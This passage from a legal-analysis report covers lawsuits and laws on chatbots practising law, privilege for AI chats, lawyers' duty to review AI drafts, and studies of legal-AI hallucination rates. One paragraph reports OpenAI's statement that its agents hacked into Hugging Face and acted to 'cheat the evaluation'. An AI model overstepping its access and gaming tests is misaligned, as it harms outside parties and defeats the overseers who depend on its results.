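In its reply, Nippon focuses on OpenAI, the defendant, rather than ChatGPT. Nippon argues that OpenAI is responsible for its product and showed the necessary intention through the way it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. But automated scanning for abuse would not be enough to show this, at least on an ordinary understanding of knowledge, because someone at the company would have to have known about this settlement.

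Nippon also argues that software can behave with intent. It cites legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and plan without human correction, behavior that the law often treats as a sign of intent in people. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. In response, Nippon points to OpenAI's own statement about an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The statement described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting to "cheat the evaluation".

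That statement is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't prove much about Dela Torre. Engineers often describe programs in terms of goals because this is a convenient way to predict what the programs will do. Even if those agents did intend to cheat on a test, that wouldn't show that a chatbot intended to break a settlement. Nippon's own dates are a bigger problem for its interference claim. On January 3, 2025, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and Nippon says she began using ChatGPT for legal help on about January 7. The chatbot may have encouraged her and made the filings possible, but it did not give her the idea.

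The licensing claim could survive even if the court decides that software has no intent. The Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, forbids any "person" to practise as an attorney without a licence. Nippon sued under that law but not under the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, the 1917 ban on companies selling legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit. OpenAI is plainly a corporation, but by relying on the older law, Nippon made it easier for OpenAI to argue about whether ChatGPT is a person.

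The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. If OpenAI lost its motion, that would mean only that Nippon's allegations, if true, could amount to a legal wrong. Nippon would then have to prove them. But such a ruling would worry every chatbot company, because ChatGPT's advice to Dela Torre differed from ordinary chatbot advice mainly in its consequences. Escher and colleagues found advice of the kind reserved for lawyers in more than half of the chatbot responses they studied.

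### A state attorney general sues

Licensing law is meant to protect clients, so state officials are better placed to enforce it than an insurer that spent money fighting a chatbot user. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed a complaint on December 1, 2026 against Elon Musk and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The state mainly alleges that Grok made sexual images of real adults and children, but its complaint also includes a claim of unauthorized practice of law.

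Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $5,000 for each willful violation of its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. A separate statute, *Unauthorized practice of law; action by attorney general* (New Mexico Statutes, 2011), lets the attorney general sue anyone he has reason to believe has practised law without authorization, or has helped someone else do so, if a lawsuit would serve the public interest.

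The part about helping someone else is unlikely to apply to a chatbot whose user is representing herself. She is allowed to do her own legal work, so the chatbot has not helped her do anything unauthorized. New Mexico would have to show that xAI itself practised law through Grok, which raises the same question as the Chicago case. But the state can bring the claim on the public's behalf, even if it has not lost money to a flood of motions.

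### DoNotPay and the robot lawyer

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay without addressing whether the company was practicing law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the commission's 2024 complaint, the company had not tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's or hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

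DoNotPay settled, and the commission finalized its order in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

The order regulates what DoNotPay promises but does not ban it from answering legal questions. A chatbot that gave poor advice while making no claims about the advice's quality would not violate the order. Researchers who write that a simulated advocate cannot replace a lawyer are therefore fairly safe. A company that advertised the experts' preference for SimCourt's lawyers over human ones would need to be more careful, because the experts did not assess advice to clients.

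Private plaintiffs had less success against DoNotPay. An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued it for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it, whereas Nippon can at least cite its legal bills as harm.

### New York's bill

New York's proposed Senate Bill S7263 would make a chatbot's operator liable for harm from "substantive" answers or advice that would count as unauthorized professional practice if a person gave them. It covers law, medicine and many other licensed occupations. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* notes that affected users could sue. Under such a law, Dela Torre, who lost her lawyer and spent months on a case she could not win, would be the natural plaintiff in the Chicago dispute instead of the insurer.

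Liability under the bill would depend on how the law would treat a person who gave the same answer, which avoids the argument over what software intends. Operators would have to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot, but that notice alone would not protect operators from liability. This is nearly the opposite of the Texas exemption, under which a clear warning can take software outside the definition of legal practice.

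The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the bill in January 2026, though it spoke only for itself, not for the whole association. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee agreed that chatbots giving professional advice can mislead and harm the public. But it had "significant concerns" about a single law that also covers optometry, land surveying and interior design. It warned that such a broad law could be hard to enforce and might discourage legitimate uses of AI. It recommended starting with the professions where the risks to health, safety or constitutional rights are greatest, and noted that Nevada, Utah and Illinois had started with mental and behavioral health.

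Critics complain that the bill is vague, particularly because it does not define "substantive". The bill narrows the word by tying it to existing law on professional practice, but courts have never clearly separated legal advice from what an unlicensed person may say. If a chatbot tells the tenant only that her landlord had 21 days to return the deposit, the answer is substantive in the everyday sense, but a person without a law license could lawfully tell her the same thing. If that person told her to file in small claims court, they might be breaking the law. An operator worried about lawsuits could block both answers. The committee proposed changes to the definitions of AI and chatbots and to the required size of the notice, but no change to "substantive".

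In January the bill was with the Senate's technology committee and the Assembly's consumer affairs committee. Legislators were moving it forward around the time Nippon sued in March. The legislature's two-year session runs through 2026, so if the bill has not passed both houses by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A simulated advocate sold as a training tool would probably count as a chatbot under the bill because it provides a service through humanlike conversation, but that alone would not make its operator liable. A professor who plays opposing counsel in a classroom is not practising law, so the operator of a program that does the same in a fictional robbery case should not be liable, whether or not the program carries a warning.

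The result could change if the employee enters her own facts. Suppose the program plays her lawyer, wins, and then tells her that her claim is strong and that she should reject the $15,000. A person who told her that would be giving legal advice. The program's speech to the simulated judge is easier to defend, but a court might consider the whole session.

A "for training only" label would help the operator less than a design that keeps real disputes out. Under the bill, the operator cannot rely on a notice that the user is talking to a machine, but a notice about the program's purpose is slightly different. A court could treat the label as evidence that the employee should not have relied on the feedback, though this would be less likely if the program had invited her to upload her employment contract. The operator could reduce the risk by supplying fictional cases and ending the exercise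 with comments on her arguments instead of her prospects.

### Whether the chats stay secret

A lawyer's licence secures confidentiality, among other things, and in 2026 courts began to decide how it applies when people consult a chatbot. Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court if the purpose was legal advice. A separate rule, work-product protection, generally covers material that lawyers and their clients prepare for a lawsuit.

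In *United States v. Heppner*, New York federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Bradley Heppner, a business executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out possible defences after he learned that he was under investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because his lawyers had not asked him to make them.

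A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the judge denied the employer's request to see the material. A federal rule of civil procedure protects what a party prepares for her own lawsuit, and the judge reasoned that typing it into ChatGPT did not amount to handing it to her opponent.

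The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had lawyers who had not directed his research, while Warner was doing a lawyer's work for herself. Oddly, though, they could leave someone with a lawyer less protected than someone without one. If the employee who shouted "I resign" has no lawyer, a court that follows *Warner* would probably protect her mock trials. If she has a lawyer but rehearses alone, a court that follows *Heppner* might let her employer read the transcript, including her explanation of the evening email. She would be safer if her lawyer asked her to rehearse, because Rakoff suggested that privilege might apply when a lawyer directs a client to use a chatbot, though he did not have to decide the point. Neither ruling binds other courts.

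Rakoff also noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not provide formal legal advice. A company might welcome that answer in a case about unauthorized practice, but here it was one more reason why Heppner's conversations were not privileged.

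## What review by a qualified lawyer consists of

The AgentCourt statement requires review by qualified legal professionals but doesn't describe it. Professional rules and recent court decisions supply most of the detail, and they support a definition with four parts. Qualified review is checking of AI output, before anyone relies on it, by a lawyer who

- is competent in the matter, which means this area of law and this kind of proceeding;
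- has access to the original sources, such as judgments, statutes and evidence, and consults them;
- has the power to change the output or reject it; and
- takes responsibility for the result.

### Checks that fall short

A signature can make a lawyer responsible for a document he has never read. FindLaw reports that four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, signed filings that cited nonexistent cases. Two of the four were local counsel, lawyers licensed in the state who sponsor a colleague from elsewhere. According to *Nonexistent case citations on both sides*, the city's local counsel did not know that his colleague had used an AI research tool. He admitted that he should have read the filings when he received the court's automatic notice. The judge could hold him responsible because he had signed the filings, even though nobody had opened the sources.

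Suppose the lawyer for the employee who shouted "I resign" asks a paralegal to look up every citation in an AI-drafted brief. The paralegal may do this more carefully than the lawyer would, but she may not notice that a real, correctly quoted case applies a different legal test, and she can't take professional responsibility for the argument. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) warns that staff may lack the training to recognize misstatements of law, and holds the supervising lawyer fully responsible no matter who used the tool. It also recommends that a second lawyer or senior paralegal read AI-assisted briefs before filing, so a paralegal's check is a useful addition to the lawyer's own.

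The crudest way to check a chatbot's work with AI is to ask the same chatbot again. A lawyer did this in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fake citations notorious. When the court ordered him to produce the cases he had cited, he asked ChatGPT to summarize them instead of trying to find them, as Sharp (2025) recounts in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*.

A separate program connected to a real database is much better. It can check whether a case exists and compare a quotation with the original word by word, probably more reliably than a tired lawyer. In the *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order* (2024), a plaintiff's lawyers argued that they could validate AI output by human or electronic means, depending on how they assessed the risk of error. The American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* takes the stricter view that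 lawyers cannot delegate the checking to software.

Both positions are partly right. Software should be allowed to match quotations. But deciding whether a case supports an argument takes legal judgment, and a second model can make the same mistake as the first. A lawyer still has to answer for the result, whatever the second model concludes.

### The duties in the United States

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry. She also certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. Courts judge the inquiry by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so a lawyer can violate the rule even if she sincerely believed a citation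 was genuine.

Rule 11 covers real cases that don't support the lawyer's point, as well as invented ones. The *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) describes a Georgia lawsuit, *Medical Buyer's Group v. Pence*, in which a lawyer's briefs cited nonexistent cases and a case that did not support the point. The court publicly admonished the lawyer and later awarded the other side $10,000 in legal fees.

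Rule 11 does not cover private advice because no court receives it, but the American Bar Association's Model Rules do. They apply, for example, if the employee's lawyer copies a chatbot's opinion of the $15,000 settlement offer into an email to her. Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the client's matter reasonably needs. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers and supervisors to take reasonable steps to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 extends this duty to people without a law licence who help them.

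The association applied these rules to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under that opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a program to summarize many contracts need not always reread them all. She can check a sample of its summaries against the contracts and rely on the program if the summaries are accurate. Sampling makes sense for bulk work, but it is little help with a brief, where a single false citation can mislead the judge.

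The association's opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own rules. An ethics opinion from the Alaska Bar Association cites earlier guidance on AI from bar associations or ethics committees in at least 11 other states. Alabama's guidance, among the newest, creates no new duties but is unusually concrete about existing ones. Under it, a lawyer should treat an AI draft like one from a first-year associate, which calls for "substantive review, not just proofreading". She should also record which tool she used, what she asked it to do and how she verified the answer.

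Reviewing a language model's work is partly like supervising an inexperienced associate, but the reviewer also has to check things that a supervisor of human lawyers normally takes for granted, including whether the cited cases exist. An associate who can't find a supporting case will usually say so, while a language model may make one up.

The Alabama State Bar's guidance also covers AI agents, which can act without waiting for a lawyer's instruction. Its example is an agent that detects a new file, drafts a response to the other side's request for evidence, emails the draft to the client and puts the deadline in the calendar. If the lawyer doesn't read the draft until that evening, the client may already have relied on it. The guidance therefore calls for a documented human check before an agent acts on a client's matter. Lawyers may bill clients for the time they spend reviewing AI work,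 but not for the hours the AI saved.

Some courts' rules require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court acted in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Read narrowly, this would allow a real, accurately cited case that has nothing to do with the argument. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered but declined to adopt a certification rule for AI, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). It can still punish careless lawyers. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief, had not verified it and had not been forthcoming about it.

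Often the opponent finds the mistakes. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out that a government lawyer's response contained invented quotations and misrepresented court decisions, and the judge confirmed it. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) invites comment on whether diligence and competence require lawyers to look for such errors in an opponent's filings and tell the court. Even if lawyers have this duty, an opponent's check is not qualified review. An opposing lawyer may know the law and have the sources, but she cannot correct the brief and has no duty to the client it was written for.

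### The English rule in Ayinde

In June 2025, England's High Court dealt together with two cases in which a solicitor had relied on someone else's research. In the first, a trainee barrister, who denied using AI, cited five nonexistent cases for a man seeking temporary housing from a London council. She also wrote that a statute required the council to house him while it reviewed its decision, when the statute only provided that it "may" do so.

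The law centre that had hired the barrister did not normally check barristers' citations. Neither the solicitor nor his paralegal had thought that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. The court found the paralegal blameless because she had followed the solicitor's instructions and passed every problem on to him or the barrister. It referred the solicitor to his regulator, in part because he did too little after the council's lawyer reported that the cases could not be found.

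The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against two banking companies. The court had received 45 citations from the claimant and his solicitor, and 18 were to cases that did not exist. The claimant had found the citations with AI tools and other online sources, and the solicitor put them in his own witness statement without checking them. Sharp, who gave the court's judgment, called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research.

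Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. Those sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

This English duty expressly covers both advice to clients and documents for a court, whereas in America Rule 11 covers court documents and the professional conduct rules cover advice. The English duty also lacks Opinion 512's sliding scale, but the two are compatible because Sharp was writing about legal research, not tasks such as summarizing contracts. A tax tribunal had suggested telling an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure and asking it about the weaknesses of the case. Sharp did not think these instructions materially reduced the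 risk.

### A false brief from a lawyers' product

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is a strong warning against relying on a paid professional tool to avoid the problem. John Farris was appealing a longer sentence he had received for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal database Westlaw, and CoCounsel produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. He used the same process for the reply brief.

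The file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the judges suspicious. They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited, although all of the sources were real. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld the increase. The court did set aside an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but only because of how the lower court had counted the participants in the crime. The brief quoted that decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, but the defendant had conceded that he did.

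The lawyer had everything he needed for a proper review. He had practised for 40 years, could rewrite the draft and was responsible for it, and he could presumably have found the real opinions quickly in Westlaw. But he spent the six hours adding to the draft without properly checking its authorities, which suggests that time spent on a document is a poor measure of review.

The Sixth Circuit held that citing real cases did not excuse Farris's lawyer, and that relying on "staff" instead of a lawyer to supervise the AI's work fell short of his duties. The judges wrote that lawyers need to know how a tool can fail, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They refused to pay him for the appeal, sent the opinion to disciplinary officials, and replaced him. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. Because this was a criminal appeal, the court relied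 on the general duties of competence, candour and supervision instead of Rule 11.

In a case similar to *Farris*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction in January 2026 over eight fake citations that came from one of the leading legal research tools (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026).

### A brief that arrives at the last minute

The Pennsylvania case also involved local counsel. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, Kearney (2026) explains that local lawyers in his court swear to ensure that colleagues from elsewhere comply fully with its rules. This formally makes them a second check, but they may receive the brief shortly before the deadline, from a colleague who knows the case far better.

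A federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on that situation in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

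The judge spared him the penalty but still found that he had broken the rules. This seems a fair result for him, though it would not have helped a client who lost because of the brief. A lawyer with no time to open the sources can't carry out a review. The only useful part of it he can still do is reject the document, by refusing to file it or by asking for more time.

### Reviewing one paragraph

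Suppose an AI program drafts this paragraph for the employee's lawsuit, citing a case invented for this example:

> The plaintiff never resigned. In *Doe v. Acme Stores* (2011), the state court of appeals held that "words spoken in anger do not end a person's employment." The plaintiff shouted during a quarrel and did nothing afterwards to confirm that she was leaving. Her employer therefore dismissed her unlawfully.

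Her lawyer starts by checking whether *Doe* exists. She should search for both the name and the citation and make sure that they lead to the same decision. In *Ayinde*, one of the fake cases had the citation number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates. Even legal databases have contained fake material. The judge in *Mata* attached a fake opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, and UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, both briefly reproduced its text with working links to other fake cases.

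Next she compares the quotation with the opinion. The court wrote that words spoken in anger "do not always end" a person's employment. The program dropped "always" and turned a cautious remark into a rule, an error that software could have caught.

Deciding whether *Doe* supports the point is harder. She reads the whole opinion and learns that the court was deciding whether a man could claim unemployment benefits, and ruled against him. The remark about anger is still useful, but the court did not hold what the draft says it held. Correcting only the quotation would leave this error in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist and submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than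 200 employees.

The last sentence of the draft has a different problem. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid, so proving that the employee never resigned would not prove that her dismissal was unlawful. An employment lawyer would see this immediately, but a tax lawyer could verify every citation and miss it. The reviewer must therefore be competent in the matter, not just licensed.

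The lawyer then checks whether *Doe* is still good law, using a citator, a tool that lists later decisions citing a case. She finds that in 2019 the state's highest court treated a worker's same-day written confirmation as proof that he meant to resign. *Doe* may still help someone who only shouted, but is weak authority for someone who put her resignation in writing.

That leads the lawyer to check the facts. According to the draft, the employee did nothing to confirm that she was leaving, but the employee's evening email contradicts this. The program may never have received the email. A legal database can't reveal this error either, so the lawyer has to compare the draft with the evidence and ask her client what else she wrote.

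She must also deal with the 2019 decision openly. Under Rule 3.3 of the Model Rules, a lawyer must tell the court about binding authority that she knows is directly against her client if the other side has not mentioned it. She can still argue that the decision doesn't apply, perhaps because the employee was upset when she wrote the email. An honest version of the paragraph might read:

> The plaintiff's words did not show a settled decision to resign. As the court recognized in *Doe*, words spoken in anger do not always end a person's employment. The state's highest court has since treated a same-day written confirmation as a resignation, but the plaintiff wrote hers within hours of the quarrel, while she was still upset.

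The new paragraph still needs a reason why the dismissal was unlawful, and there may not be one. It is much less persuasive than the draft but more useful to the lawyer, who now has to decide whether making the argument serves her client. After reading it, it is hard to believe that the employee has the 70% chance of winning that would justify turning down the $15,000. The lawyer should probably put the brief aside and call her client about the offer.

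## How often review catches the errors

The employee's lawyer found the problems in that paragraph because she opened the sources, knew employment law and compared the draft with the evidence. Nobody knows how often real lawyers catch such problems. Courts record only the failures that somebody notices, and researchers have mostly tested the tools instead of the people who check their output.

### Failures that courts recorded

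Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of failures, the AI Hallucination Cases database. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI and finds or implies that someone relied on invented material. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve false quotations or misdescribed cases.

The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, and 2,334 by late November, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

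Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded the October version and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

The growth in cases may have stopped. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, and Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models. But part of the decline could be due to delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, and the database had listed only 690 of those in mid-December 2025. Charlotin evidently found many of the older cases later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

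None of these counts is an error rate. To calculate one, a researcher would also need to know how many filings people prepared with AI and what share of the faulty ones courts noticed:

error rate = recorded cases / (share noticed × filings prepared with AI)

Suppose US lawyers filed 500,000 AI-assisted documents in the period that produced those 361 cases. If courts noticed one faulty document in ten, about 0.7% of the documents were faulty, or about 7% if courts noticed only one in a hundred. The number of documents and both detection rates are guesses.

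The number of AI-assisted filings is large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection. Charlotin thinks there are not many hallucination cases, "all things considered". Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) says the recorded cases may be a tiny share of US litigation, but that the real danger is the cases that go undetected.

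The database also mixes cases in which a lawyer checked a brief and missed the error with cases in which the lawyer never checked it. The lawyers in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Farris* had not properly checked the authorities, so those cases are evidence that lawyers skip review, but they provide almost no evidence of how well review works when lawyers do it. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, found that 90% of the firms in the lawyer cases up to October 2025 were solo practices or small firms. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, although they make up most of the firms in the country.

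### How often the tools err

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) was the first serious test of professional legal research products, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, after both companies had advertised that searching real legal sources avoided or eliminated hallucinations. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, including answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. That was better than GPT-4 on its own, but far from what the companies had promised.

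By 2025, AI products were outscoring lawyers on some research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three specialized products with lawyers from a US firm on 200 questions, most of them supplied by large law firms. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. The graders did not know who had written each answer. Accuracy counted for half the score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

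The AI products beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points. The lawyers' wins averaged 9 points and came mostly on questions that needed context, judgment or the law of several jurisdictions. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the lawyers, because they tend to write short answers and lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication. Still, a client could no longer assume that an unaided lawyer's research was better than an AI product's.

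Law professors also preferred AI in a study of teaching, choosing its answers over their colleagues' 75% of the time. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes how 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, then compared anonymous answers from colleagues and from AI. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. These were explanations for students, which are closer to legal information than to legal advice, but the 12% is evidence that human experts make mistakes too.

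AI products can outperform lawyers and still need checking. The products in the Vals AI test averaged only about 80% for accuracy. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial at a public defender's office in which experienced lawyers put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the answers. That figure is not comparable with the others, because the problems included missed nuances of a case as well as legal errors.

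A vendor could honestly advertise very different error rates for the same legal AI system, depending on whether it counts faulty claims or answers that contain them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, broke the answers of eight legal search systems into separate claims and checked each one. On questions about the EU's data protection law, the system with the lowest rate of faulty claims used GPT-5, and 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, and 20.1% of the answers had at least one faulty claim.

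A tool's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 scenarios from Indian contract law and asked each for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave four wrong verdicts with a score of 9 or more, Perplexity gave nine and Meta AI gave 19. All three did worst on questions about recent changes to the law, where ChatGPT was right in seven cases out of ten. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a supreme court judge and reach a definite conclusion, which may explain some of their confidence.

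*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. The models tested are already behind those lawyers can use now, which probably make fewer mistakes, so the numbers are best read as evidence of which mistakes persist. Invented cases are becoming rarer, but a tool can still cite a real case for something the court never decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes scoring whether the cited authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of a case, which is a much harder test than whether the case exists.

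### People working with the tools

Several randomized trials have graded the finished work of law students who used AI. These trials test the tool and the person together, which is closer to legal practice than testing a tool alone.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) describes a second trial, which used better tools. In it, 127 students did six assignments, some without AI and some with either OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, or Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. Both tools substantially improved the quality of four of the six assignments.

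According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students with Vincent AI handed in work with about as many hallucinations as students with no AI. Students with o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more hallucinations. They could have edited the text before handing it in, so these errors got past a human reader. The result for Vincent AI is harder to interpret, because the students may have caught its hallucinations or it may have produced few.

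A third trial tested whether AI weakens the skills that a reviewer needs. About 100 upper-level students summarized legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and did not reduce students' later understanding of the law. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early even did better later without it. These results are encouraging, but an experiment with a few tasks cannot show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's skills.

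Testing whether review catches errors requires planting errors in a draft and counting how many the students catch, which these trials did not do. The clearest experiment of that kind comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

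| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience reduced this automation bias, but even the most experienced radiologists usually erred when the suggestion was wrong. A lawyer can open a cited case and compare it with the draft, whereas the radiologists had no answer to look up. The results are therefore a better guide to how well a lawyer would judge an argument's strength than to how well she would check a quotation.

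Reviewers may also check too little until a mistake embarrasses them. John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students to rate how often they verified AI citations, from 1 to 5. Students who had come across fake citations several times averaged 4.2, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The survey can't show which came first, since students who check more will also find more fakes. Evidence from law firms is thinner. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* covers a consultancy's report that junior lawyers are losing judgment through dependence on AI, but the consultancy relied on interviews with 16 senior leaders and did not test anyone's work.

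### Thirty citations

Even a good tool and a careful reviewer will let some errors through in a long document. Suppose a brief contains n citations, each has a probability f of being faulty, and the reviewer catches a share c of the faults. If the faults are independent of each other, the chance that at least one remains is

P = 1 − (1 − f(1 − c))ⁿ

If 3% of citations are faulty, an unreviewed brief with 30 citations has a 60% chance of containing at least one fault. A reviewer who catches 90% of the faults reduces the rate to 0.3% per citation and the chance of a faulty brief to about 9%. A lawyer who files one such reviewed brief a week would still file four or five faulty ones a year.

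The assumption of independence is only approximately right, but it is still useful. For the GPT-5 system that Das and colleagues tested, 18 claims, each with a 1.5% chance of being faulty, would give a 24% chance of a faulty answer. The actual figure was 20%, partly because some answers contained several faults.

The next table shows what happens if tools improve and reviewers relax.

| Fault rate per citation | Share of faults caught | Chance that a fault remains in the brief |
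|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 60% |
| 3% | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 3% |
| 1% | 70% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 0% | 9% |

If the tool makes a third as many errors but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, just as many errors remain in the finished brief. If the catch rate falls to 50%, more errors remain than before. A tool that makes a tenth as many errors as the original, used without review, leaves as many in the brief as the original did with a 90% catch rate.

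Reviewers probably pay less attention when errors become rare, though perhaps not by enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They were about four times as likely to miss each tool, but tools were 50 times rarer, so they missed far fewer in total. If lawyers behave similarly, better software will still mean fewer faulty briefs, but the remaining faults will be more likely to reach the judge.

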